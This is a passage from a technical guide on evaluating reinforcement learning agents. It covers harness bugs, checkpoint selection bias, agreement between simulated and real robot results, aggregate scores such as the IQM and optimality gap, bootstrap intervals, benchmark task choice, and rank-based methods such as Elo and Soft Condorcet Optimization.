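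The target motion was impossible. In the lifted pose, the robot would tip over because its centre of mass was 0.21 m to the side of the supporting foot. None of Bora's seven changes to the reward, starting state and exploration produced a leg lift. Checking the balance of the target pose and playing the motion once in the simulator can reveal such a problem before training. Playing the motion can also reveal an unreachable success condition. One condition required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the swing, but in the target motion at half height, the foot was in the air for only about 30%.

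Other errors came from what the harness left out or how it summarised the results:

- **An unmeasured joint:** After Bora removed a penalty on waist movement, the waist stayed at its 45° limit in every step. The logged statistics still looked better than those of the later, corrected policy, with a reward of 27.4 against 25.7 and falls in 2.8% of cases against 5.3%. Recording the time each joint spends near its limits would have caught this.
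- **"Every" computed as "some":** A harness was supposed to find the largest push that the robot survives in every direction. It instead reported the largest push with no falls in at least one direction, while another direction had a 38% fall rate. If the largest safe pushes are 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 m/s in four directions, the robot survives only 0.5 m/s in every direction, but this harness would report 2.0.
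- **A test that became easier:** The saved files contained the network but not the difficulty level. When training resumed for the next stage, the top commanded speed dropped from 1.7 to 1.0 m/s and the terrain level from 5.6 to 3.5. Comparing stages requires a fixed set of test conditions.

All of this comes from one author's single line of training, with one seed and no physical robot. It is good evidence that these errors can happen, and the calculations explain why, but we can't infer from it how common they are.

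### Actions that the simulator drops

*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) reports errors of this kind in CAGE Challenge 4, a widely used benchmark in which a team of agents defends a simulated company network. If an agent chooses an action while its previous one is still running, the simulator drops the new action without an error message. If the dropped action was a Restore, which returns a machine to a clean state, the simulator still deducts 1 point. The documented observation does not include whether an agent is busy.

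The two leading published defenders, KEEP and H-MARL, check for this in their own code. They normally score about −191 and −131 per episode. When Rice and colleagues switched off the check during testing, KEEP's score fell by 99.58 points and H-MARL's by 145.98, even though the simulator executed the same H-MARL actions at every step. A harness that logs the actions an agent requests will therefore also count actions the simulator never executed.

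The penalty for Restores, which the documentation's reward tables don't mention, accounts for 40.3 of the 50.89 points separating the two defenders in a paired comparison. H-MARL does lead under the benchmark's rules, but its lead is much weaker evidence of how well each agent protects the network than readers might assume.

The evaluation script also fixes the environment's random seed but not the policy's. Rice and colleagues estimated the standard error of a 100-episode mean at about 6.3 points, and copies of the same policy could score as much as 14.9 points apart on the same environment seeds. The top two entries on the leaderboard were 4.65 points apart, which is less than one standard error.

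### Which checkpoint to report

An agent's performance often falls as well as rises during training, so its final policy may be worse than an earlier one. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* measured how much this matters, using PPO on seven simulated control tasks with 30 seeds each. To estimate the true return of every policy along the way, the researchers ran each one for 500 episodes. They compared three rules for choosing which policy to report:

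- the last policy;
- the policy with the best mean over the 50 most recent training episodes;
- the policy with the best mean over five separate validation episodes, with the total cost of validation limited to about 20% of the cost of training.

They measured the drop from the best policy so far as

$$\delta = \frac{f_{\text{best}} - f_{\text{now}}}{f_{\text{best}} - \min(f_{\text{now}},\ f_{\text{mean}})}$$

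where $f$ is a policy's return and $f_{\text{mean}}$ is the average over all policies so far. A value of 0 means that the current policy is the best yet, and 1 means that it has dropped to the average or below. The median ranged from 0.02 on Lunar Lander to 0.44 on Walker2d, a two-legged walking task.

The last policy was often good enough. On a scale from the worst policy found during training (0) to the best (1), its median score was at least 0.75 in 20 of 21 combinations of task and training phase. The exception was early training on the four-legged Ant, where it was below 0.25. The policy chosen by validation had a median score of at least 0.75 in all 21. Excluding ties, it was better than the last policy in 66% of comparisons when $\delta$ was below 0.25, 95% when $\delta$ was between 0.25 and 0.75, and 100% when $\delta$ was above 0.75.

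Choosing a policy based on training episodes was only slightly better than taking the last policy. Those episodes contain exploration noise, and many come from earlier policies.

The researchers chose the numbers of episodes and the 20% limit by trying several values on the same tasks and keeping the most accurate ones, so the results probably overstate the accuracy of both rules that use them. They also tested only PPO. Still, validation is a sensible default when returns fluctuate, and a paper should state which rule it used.

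### Choosing and scoring on the same episodes

A policy's reported score should not come from the validation episodes used to select it. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 checkpoints on 50 rollouts each, and all of them have a true success rate of 60%. By luck, the highest score will be about 73% on average. Reporting that score would make the agent appear about 13 percentage points better than it is. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new rollouts would give about 60%.

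Unlike the error in the push test, this bias shrinks with more rollouts. With 500 rollouts per checkpoint, the highest score would be about 64%. But the bias grows with the number of checkpoints, so someone who saves the agent more frequently needs more rollouts per checkpoint.

In *What Broke & Why* (2026), Verma's guide to training language models, a checkpoint scored 66.7% on one question set and 41.7% on another, with about 36 questions from each. On 500 samples, the scores were 55.6% and 35.0%. With 36 questions the margin of error is about 16 points, so chance alone could explain both drops, but selection would also produce drops like these.

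*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a way to measure the bias. The evaluator randomly splits the test items into two halves, chooses a checkpoint using one half, and scores it on both. The checkpoint's score on the half used to choose it minus its score on the other half, averaged over many such splits, estimates the bias. The same method works with a robot's starting positions in place of test items.

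### Measuring agreement with the real world

Even a correct simulated score may not predict how an agent performs outside the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) defines the performance gap as the difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in reality. Someone choosing between agents can tolerate a large gap if the simulator ranks them in the same order as their real-world performance.

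There are two common measures of agreement. For $N$ policies with simulated success rates $S_i$ and real success rates $R_i$, the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}}$$

A value of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, even if every simulated rate is too high. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures errors in the order:

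$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j\ \lvert R_i - R_j\rvert \cdot \mathbb{1}\bigl[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\bigr]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the simulator orders the two policies wrongly and 0 otherwise. Each policy therefore contributes its worst misordering, weighted by the real difference in success. The best result is 0.

Suppose three robots succeed in 60%, 50% and 20% of real trials, and in 70%, 80% and 40% of simulated ones. The correlation is high, at 0.88, but the simulation wrongly ranks the second robot first. The MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 3, or about 0.07, because the first two robots are only 10 points apart in real trials.

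### How well simulators have predicted real results

Reinforcement learning can make simulated results agree less with real ones, because agents may learn to exploit errors in the simulator. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) compared navigation agents in the Habitat simulator with the same agents on a real robot. With the settings of a 2019 competition, the correlation between success in simulation and success on the robot was only 0.18. Agents had learned to slide along walls in the simulator, which doesn't work in a real building. With other simulator settings, simulated results were highly predictive of results on the robot.

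Newer results for robot arms are better, though most concern policies that imitate demonstrations. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested five systems on 45 matched arrangements of objects, running each system on each arrangement once in simulation and once on a low-cost physical arm. Four were learned policies trained on simulated demonstrations. The fifth was a language model that wrote control code and used one of the four policies, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping.

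| System | Simulated successes | Real successes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 of 45 (84%) | 29 of 45 (64%) | 20 points |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 of 45 (67%) | 24 of 45 (53%) | 13 points |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 of 45 (56%) | 11 of 45 (24%) | 31 points |
| π0.5 | 22 of 45 (49%) | 8 of 45 (18%) | 31 points |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 of 45 (24%) | 7 of 45 (16%) | 9 points |

The simulator ranks the five systems in the same order as the real-world tests, so the MMRV is 0, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.169. A random ordering would match the real one with a probability of 1 in 120. However, the evidence for the order of the last two systems, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, is weak because they differ by only one success in the real-world tests.

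Policies that did better in simulation also did better on the physical arm, but the margins differed. π0.5 led MolmoAct2 by 24 points in simulation and by 2 on the physical arm. Galaxea 0.5 led GR00T by 11 points in simulation and by 29 on the physical arm. One cause was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock away. GR00T put a single object in the bin in 9 of 9 simulated trials but 3 of 9 real ones.

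Hickok recommends treating simulated success as an upper bound on real success, which is reasonable for this setup but does not hold everywhere. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one policy stacked dishes in 100% of real trials but only 34% of simulated ones, and the simulator still had no rank violations on that task.

In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) built a simulator with Gaussian splatting, a technique that reconstructs a realistic 3D scene from video. They tested checkpoints of four imitation-learning methods on packing a plush toy, threading a rope through a clip and pushing a block. They ran 20, 27 or 16 real trials per checkpoint, depending on the task. With the same number of simulated trials, the correlations between simulated and real results were between 0.901 and 0.944. With 200 simulated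 starting positions per checkpoint, the lowest correlation was 0.897.

These correlations may be higher than an evaluator would see when choosing among finished agents. The checkpoints come from different stages of training, so their success rates vary widely, and it is easier in simulation to tell a half-trained policy from a good one than to tell two good ones apart. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) notes that Pearson correlation can be unstable when policies have similar real success rates.

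The two measures can also disagree about which simulator is better. On the rope task, a standard simulator had a correlation of 0.237 and an MMRV of 0.270. The splatting simulator without its colour correction had a much better correlation (0.714) but a worse MMRV (0.343). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the standard simulator's consistently low success rates, which leave fewer chances for a rank violation. In the formula above, a tie in simulation counts as a misordering for only one of the two policies.

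Running more simulated episodes does not help if the simulator ranks policies in the wrong order. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) tested five policies over 3,876 episodes in a simulator built to match real robots. The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between the simulated results and published real results was 0.60, which, with no ties, means that eight of the ten pairs were in the right order. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), the better of two policies also scored higher in simulation in eight of nine comparisons, although the simulated success rates were wrong by 31 points on average. In the ninth comparison, the second policy was 36 points ahead in simulation, but the first was 5 points ahead in reality.

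There is less evidence on agents trained by reinforcement learning. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested checkpoints from such training on two tasks with a real robot and found that real success generally rose with simulated success. Agents trained with rewards in a simulator can learn to exploit it, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a good correlation found there for imitation policies also applies to them.

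A few real trials can help correct simulated results. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated rollouts. In 40 matched trials, it succeeds in 75% of the simulated versions and 60% of the real ones. The simulator overestimates success by 15 percentage points on the matched trials, and subtracting this from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 55%. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that such a correction holds only for the policies and conditions used to calculate it. If simulated and real outcomes correlate only weakly from trial to trial, adding simulated rollouts gives no more precision than the real trials alone, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026).

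### A checklist for the harness

1. Run the same agent twice under different names, and ignore differences between agents that are no larger.
2. Script one policy that should succeed, one that should fail and one that does nothing, and check that every measure gives the expected result.
3. Vary the timing of resets and disturbances separately for each rollout.
4. Fix the starting conditions and difficulty, set seeds for both the simulator and the policy, and state whether the policy samples its actions.
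5. Log the actions that the simulator executed, and count violations to the end of the rollout instead of using a counter that latches at the first.
6. Next to every average, store the worst joint, direction or time step.
7. Choose the checkpoint on one set of starting positions and score it on another, with a confidence interval.
8. If the agent will leave the simulator, run several agents of the same kind in both settings before trusting the simulated ranking.

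## Comparing agents across seeds and tasks

A harness that avoids these errors still produces many results to compare. Training one algorithm with five seeds on each of 26 games gives 130 policies, each with its own return, success rate and violation rate. To say which of two algorithms is better, the evaluator has to reduce these results to a few numbers, and the choice of method can change which algorithm ranks higher.

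### Putting tasks on one scale

Success rates run from 0 to 1 on every task, so an evaluator can average them directly. Returns have no common scale, because one game may pay 20 points for a good performance and another 20,000. The usual remedy is a normalised score, which uses two reference levels for each task:

$$x = \frac{\text{score} - \text{low reference}}{\text{high reference} - \text{low reference}}$$

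Researchers usually normalize Atari scores so that random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. If random play gets 10 points and the human gets 110, an agent that gets 60 points has a normalized score of 0.5.

Normalised scores can become very large when the random and human reference scores are close together. If a random policy earned 10 points and the human 12, an agent with 34 points would have a normalised score of 12. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, note that two algorithms had normalised scores above 50 on the Atari game James Bond. In an average over 55 games, that score alone adds more than 0.9, while playing all 55 games at human level would give an average of 1.

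Researchers also choose the reference scores used to normalize results. Many papers using Procgen, a set of 16 games, divided each score by that of PPO, the algorithm they built on, and a few games then dominated the mean. For Procgen, Agarwal and colleagues recommend normalizing with estimates of the lowest and highest possible scores in each game instead.

### Three agents and three winners

In an invented example, three agents attempt the same eight tasks once each. The table gives their normalised scores.

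| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 12 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The mean and the median are the most common summaries. The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target $\gamma$, usually 1, and ignores anything above the target:

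$$\text{Gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(\gamma - x_i,\ 0)$$

| Summary | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.94 | 0.64 | 0.80 | A |
| Median | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.80 | B |
| IQM | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.80 | C |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | C |

A has the highest mean because it scored 12 on one task, and without that task its mean would be 0.50. B has the highest median, which would still be 0.90 if B had scored zero on its three worst tasks. The IQM excludes A's 12 but includes one of B's three failures, so C ranks first.

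The IQM pools the scores of all runs on all tasks before trimming. The median in most papers is instead the median of the tasks' average scores across seeds. Pooling gives tasks with more seeds more influence. *FERPO* (2026) corrects for this by giving each task the same total weight. In its set of 22 tasks, a run has a weight of 1/220 if its task has ten seeds and 1/440 if it has twenty.

Another summary, the probability of improvement, estimates how likely algorithm X is to beat algorithm Y on a randomly chosen task out of $M$:

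$$\text{PoI} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_M}{M}$$

To find $p_m$ for task $m$, the evaluator compares every run of X with every run of Y and takes the share that X wins, counting ties as half. B beats C on five of the eight tasks, so its probability of improvement over C is 0.625. But this measure ignores the size of the differences, and B wins those five tasks by 0.1 or 0.2 while losing the other three by 0.6 or 0.7.

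A performance profile plots the share of runs that score above each level $\tau$, so it doesn't require choosing a summary. Four points on the three profiles are enough to show why the summaries conflict.

| Share of scores above | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 0.85 | 12.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |

The profiles cross here, so which agent is best depends on which scores matter. Agarwal and colleagues note that profiles usually cross when a benchmark has many tasks. If one agent's profile lay above the others everywhere, that agent would have the highest mean, median and IQM.

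### Uncertainty from the seeds

A new set of seeds would give different scores. The stratified bootstrap estimates how much the summary would change:

1. For each task with $N$ runs, draw $N$ scores at random from those runs, putting each one back after drawing it.
2. Compute the IQM, or another summary, of all the drawn scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

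The method needs several runs per task. With only one, as in the invented example, every draw is identical, so the interval has no width even though the true uncertainty may be large. In tests on Atari, Agarwal and colleagues found the intervals were reliable with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Bootstrapping the mean of a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs for reliable intervals, because it can't pool information across games.

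These intervals describe new training runs on the same tasks. To estimate how an algorithm would do on other tasks of the same kind, the evaluator can also draw the tasks at random. On Atari, this made the intervals much wider.

The number of seeds needed varies between tasks. Tomilin and colleagues ran 20 seeds on eight CRAX tasks and measured the 95% interval around the mean final score. On average, the interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With three seeds, the ranking of the methods was still unclear.

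Small numbers of seeds are especially misleading when runs either succeed or fail. In MountainCar, a car must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. Each run of one algorithm from *RLDISCOVER* (2026) either solved the task with a return of about −130 or failed with −200. The algorithm averaged −178.6 over three seeds and −144.9 over ten, of which eight succeeded. If its true success rate is 80%, about 10% of three-seed sets will contain at least two failures. "Eight of ten runs solved the task" is a better summary than either mean, since no run scored close to them.

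### Published comparisons that did not hold up

Agarwal and colleagues introduced the interquartile mean (IQM) to reinforcement learning after re-examining published results. They focused on Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an algorithm two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. Most papers used three or five runs per game. The researchers trained five algorithms 100 times on every game, then sampled small sets of those runs to see what a typical paper would have reported.

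The medians varied so much that estimating them precisely would have taken 50 to 100 runs per game. They were also biased. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median changed by 0.05 between 3 and 100 runs, while the expected interquartile mean (IQM) changed by only 0.006.

The table lists the comparisons that looked different after reanalysis, here and on other benchmarks.

| Published claim | Result of the reanalysis |
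|---|---|
| OTR beats DER on Atari 100k | DER may be better |
| CURL beats DER on Atari 100k | DER is better under the same test procedure |
| SUNRISE beats DER on Atari 100k | A different test procedure explains much of the gain |
| M-IQN beats Rainbow on full-length Atari | The intervals overlap heavily |
| C51 is much better than DQN on full-length Atari | The intervals overlap if DQN uses a newer optimiser |
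| UCB-DrAC beats PLR on Procgen | The probability of improvement is only 40–50% |

CURL reported the best of ten evaluations during training, and SUNRISE picked the best of eight settings for each game. Both used the same results for selection and scoring. On six robot-control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones their papers claimed they improved on.

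Only the comparison between CURL and DER clearly reverses. For most of the others, the reanalysis shows that the evidence was too weak to support the claim, which may still be true.

### What the IQM leaves out

The IQM can hide failures that happen in up to a quarter of runs. Suppose 24 of 100 runs score 0 and the other 76 score 0.9. The IQM is 0.9, the same as if all 100 runs had scored 0.9.

The choice of summary statistic affects real comparisons. *R2R2* (2026) presents a method for stabilising agents that learn many times from the same experience. Its advantage was larger on the mean than on the interquartile mean (IQM), because some runs of the older methods collapsed and the IQM excluded them. In *SUN* (2026), which is about exploration, one version of the method ranked second on the IQM of environment coverage but fifth on the median. It had collapsed on some seeds of the two hardest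 mazes.

Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025) object in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the IQM removes entire tasks. If scores differ more between games than between seeds, the lowest quarter of scores, which the IQM discards, will consist mostly of complete sets of runs on the hardest games. On Atari 100k, DIAMOND had the best mean score (1.46) but did worse than the other agents compared on the 13 games where agents tend to lag behind people. Its average on the other 13 games was 21 times as high, which works out to roughly 2.8 against 0.13.

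They propose taking the mean $a$ on the games that suit agents and the mean $h$ on the games that suit humans, and combining them with a harmonic mean:

$$\frac{2ah}{a+h}$$

This score can never exceed $2h$, so an agent can't make up for poor results on the hard games by excelling at the easy ones. However, the split between hard and easy games depends on how four earlier agents performed, and the formula isn't meaningful if either group's mean is negative. JEDI, the agent that Lim and colleagues introduce, ranks first on this measure, so it would be useful to see how the measure works in other researchers' comparisons.

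The IQM is meant to describe typical performance, and Agarwal and colleagues never proposed using it alone. They recommend performance profiles, which include every run, and the optimality gap, which counts every shortfall. They also suggest reporting the mean of the lowest quarter of runs. In the example with 24 failures, that mean is 0.04, compared with 0.9 for the algorithm that never fails.

That is a good answer for papers that follow the whole recommendation, but many readers will see only the IQM. The IQM is especially unsuitable as the only summary of safety violations because it drops the quarter of runs with the most violations.

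### The choice of tasks

Running more seeds does not make up for a poor choice of benchmark tasks. Castro compared DQN, an early deep learning algorithm for Atari, with Rainbow, which adds several improvements to it. He computed the interquartile mean (IQM) with five seeds on different subsets of the games, and the ranking of the two algorithms depended on the subset.

Tanaka and Mahmood ran DQN and Rainbow 100 times on each of five Atari games that earlier researchers had selected as representative. Averaged over the games, on a scale from 0 to 100, Rainbow's 5th-percentile run scored 49, far above the 28 scored by DQN's 95th-percentile run. Extra seeds would be unlikely to change the winner on those five games, but we couldn't use them to predict which algorithm would win on another five.

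Castro recommends relying less on aggregates and analysing each game separately. That helps people understand an algorithm, but choosing one for a new task still requires an aggregate, preferably over similar tasks. He adds that algorithms may train with different discounts but must be evaluated with the same one when they are compared.

Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of these choices, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They used 114 datasets to test ten algorithms that learn from recorded behaviour, without practising in the simulator. Across all 57 datasets with continuous actions, such as motor torques, the algorithm ACT came first on both the IQM and the optimality gap. On the MuJoCo subset, which consists of simulated walking and balancing tasks, IQL had the best IQM and ACT had the best optimality gap.

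The researchers then drew thousands of random subsets from the 57 datasets. A different algorithm came first on both measures in 25% of the subsets of 10 datasets, 15% of the subsets of 20 and about 10% of the subsets of 25. Searching the subsets, they also found benchmarks of 10 to 12 datasets on which ACT, DT or BCQ won by a clear margin. A well-known earlier paper had used 12 datasets, so an author who chose datasets selectively could publish a benchmark of normal size with almost any of these algorithms as the winner.

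These percentages probably understate the problem for new tasks, because each subset is compared with a full benchmark that includes it. But the leading algorithms often had similar overall scores, so a change of winner may make very little practical difference.

### Tuning and seeds

An algorithm's results also depend on its hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate. When Omi and colleagues ran the original code with published or recommended settings on 49 datasets, BCQ ranked above IQL. After they tuned both, IQL ranked above BCQ on the IQM and the optimality gap.

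As Castro recounts, the first Atari 100k paper reported that its algorithm, SimPLe, beat Rainbow, but other researchers later found that a well-tuned Rainbow was significantly stronger.

In 92% of 731 algorithm-dataset combinations, scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds. Running 20 seeds with one arbitrary setting therefore gives a precise estimate of how well that setting works, but provides little evidence about the algorithm. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so seeds matter more after tuning.

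Omi and colleagues recommend trying 25 to 50 settings per algorithm as a compromise. On the continuous tasks, most of the improvement in scores came within that number of trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took more trials to stabilize. An evaluator can therefore have a good agent well before having good evidence that its algorithm is the best. Every algorithm should also get the same tuning budget, since otherwise the comparison partly measures how much effort went into tuning each one.

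### Adding up ranks

Some evaluators rank the algorithms on each measure and add up the ranks, which avoids putting the measures on a common scale. *Domain-Driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Deshkar and colleagues, 2025) does this for eight versions of two algorithms, DDPG and TD3. The agents set lockdowns and vaccination drives for a simulated community of 1,000 people during an epidemic.

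In the experiment where good masks were scarce, standard TD3 ranked first of eight on a reliability score but sixth on a "domain-driven" score. The components of the domain-driven score do not support the interpretation that the algorithm is reliable but controls epidemics badly.

| Part of the domain-driven score | TD3's rank |
|---|---|
| Mean reward in training | 4 |
| Share of possible states visited in training | 7 |
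| Combined coverage of states and actions in training | 8 |
| Test sequences that end in the best state | 3 |
| Median reward in testing | 5 |

Only the fourth row measures an epidemic outcome. In the best state, mild infections, hospital cases and households in severe financial trouble are each below 5%. TD3 reached this state in 72% of its test sequences, compared with 80% for the best version. Its overall rank is low mainly because it visited few states in training. State coverage may matter to someone studying exploration, but it does not directly measure how well the finished policy controls an epidemic. Without the two coverage measures, TD3 would rank fourth.

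TD3's first place on reliability is also weak evidence. Two of the four parts of that score rank the eight versions in opposite orders, so they cancel out. TD3 ties with four others on the third part, so its lead over those four comes entirely from the last part, which measures how far performance falls below its earlier peak.

When masks are plentiful, the domain-driven score is more misleading. TD3 ranked first on it, although only 35% of its test sequences ended in the best state, compared with 100% for two other versions. A health authority would want one of those two, and could identify them from those percentages alone.

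### Elo and Soft Condorcet Optimization

Rating systems also use only the order of the scores. Elo, which comes from chess, gives each agent $i$ a rating $\theta_i$ and predicts that it will beat agent $j$ with probability

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\theta_j - \theta_i)/400}}$$

In the Elo system, an agent with a 400-point lead wins about 91% of the time. An evaluator can rate agents that work alone by treating each task as a match that the agent with the higher score wins, then fitting the ratings to the results.

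Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, treat each task as a voter who ranks the agents. Their method looks for the overall ranking that disagrees with the voters on the fewest pairs of agents. Counting disagreements gives a function with sudden jumps, which is hard to minimise, so they replace it with a smooth one:

$$L = \sum_{\text{tasks}}\ \sum_{a \text{ above } b} \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\theta_a - \theta_b)/\tau}}$$

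The inner sum covers every pair in which agent $a$ ranks above agent $b$ on the task. Each term is close to 0 if $a$'s rating is clearly higher than $b$'s and close to 1 if it is clearly lower, and $\tau$ controls how gradual the change is. If one agent beats every other agent on a majority of tasks, the method is guaranteed to rank it first, whereas Elo may not.

Elo and Soft Condorcet Optimization rank the three agents from the invented example differently. B ties with A at four tasks each and beats C by five to three. C beats A by 6.5 to 1.5, counting the tie on task 7 as half a win each. When every pair meets equally often, Elo ranks agents by total wins, so C comes first with 9.5, followed by B with 9 and A with 5.5. Soft Condorcet Optimization ranks B first because no agent beats B head to head, and C's large margin over A does not make up for its loss to B.

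*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly such methods find the right ranking from noisy results. In each of 10,000 rounds, a method received the scores of two agents on one task and updated its ranking. The table gives the share of agent pairs ranked in the wrong order, averaged over all rounds, for eight agents on artificial data and on 57 Atari games.

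| Method | Artificial data | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Elo | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Of the three methods, averaging did best on artificial data and worst on Atari, even though the researchers had rescaled each game's scores. But nobody knows the true order of the Atari agents, so the study judged the methods against the ranking with the fewest disagreements across games. Soft Condorcet Optimization tries to find almost exactly that ranking, so the test favours it. A user who cares about the size of the score differences could reasonably prefer a different order.

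Rankings don't require normalised scores and can handle missing results. In simulated tournaments, Soft Condorcet Optimization was the most accurate of the methods tested when at least 59% of the data was missing. But rankings ignore the size of the differences between scores. A's score of 12 on task 8 counts no more than a score of 1.1 would, and an agent that narrowly wins most tasks but fails badly on the rest can outrank one that avoids those failures.

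A single ranking also hides disagreement between tasks. On 15 of the 57 Atari games, at least 8 of the 28 pairs of agents were in the opposite order from the overall ranking. A rating is also only relative to the other agents in the comparison, so a delivery robot that drops half its parcels can still come first if the others do no better.
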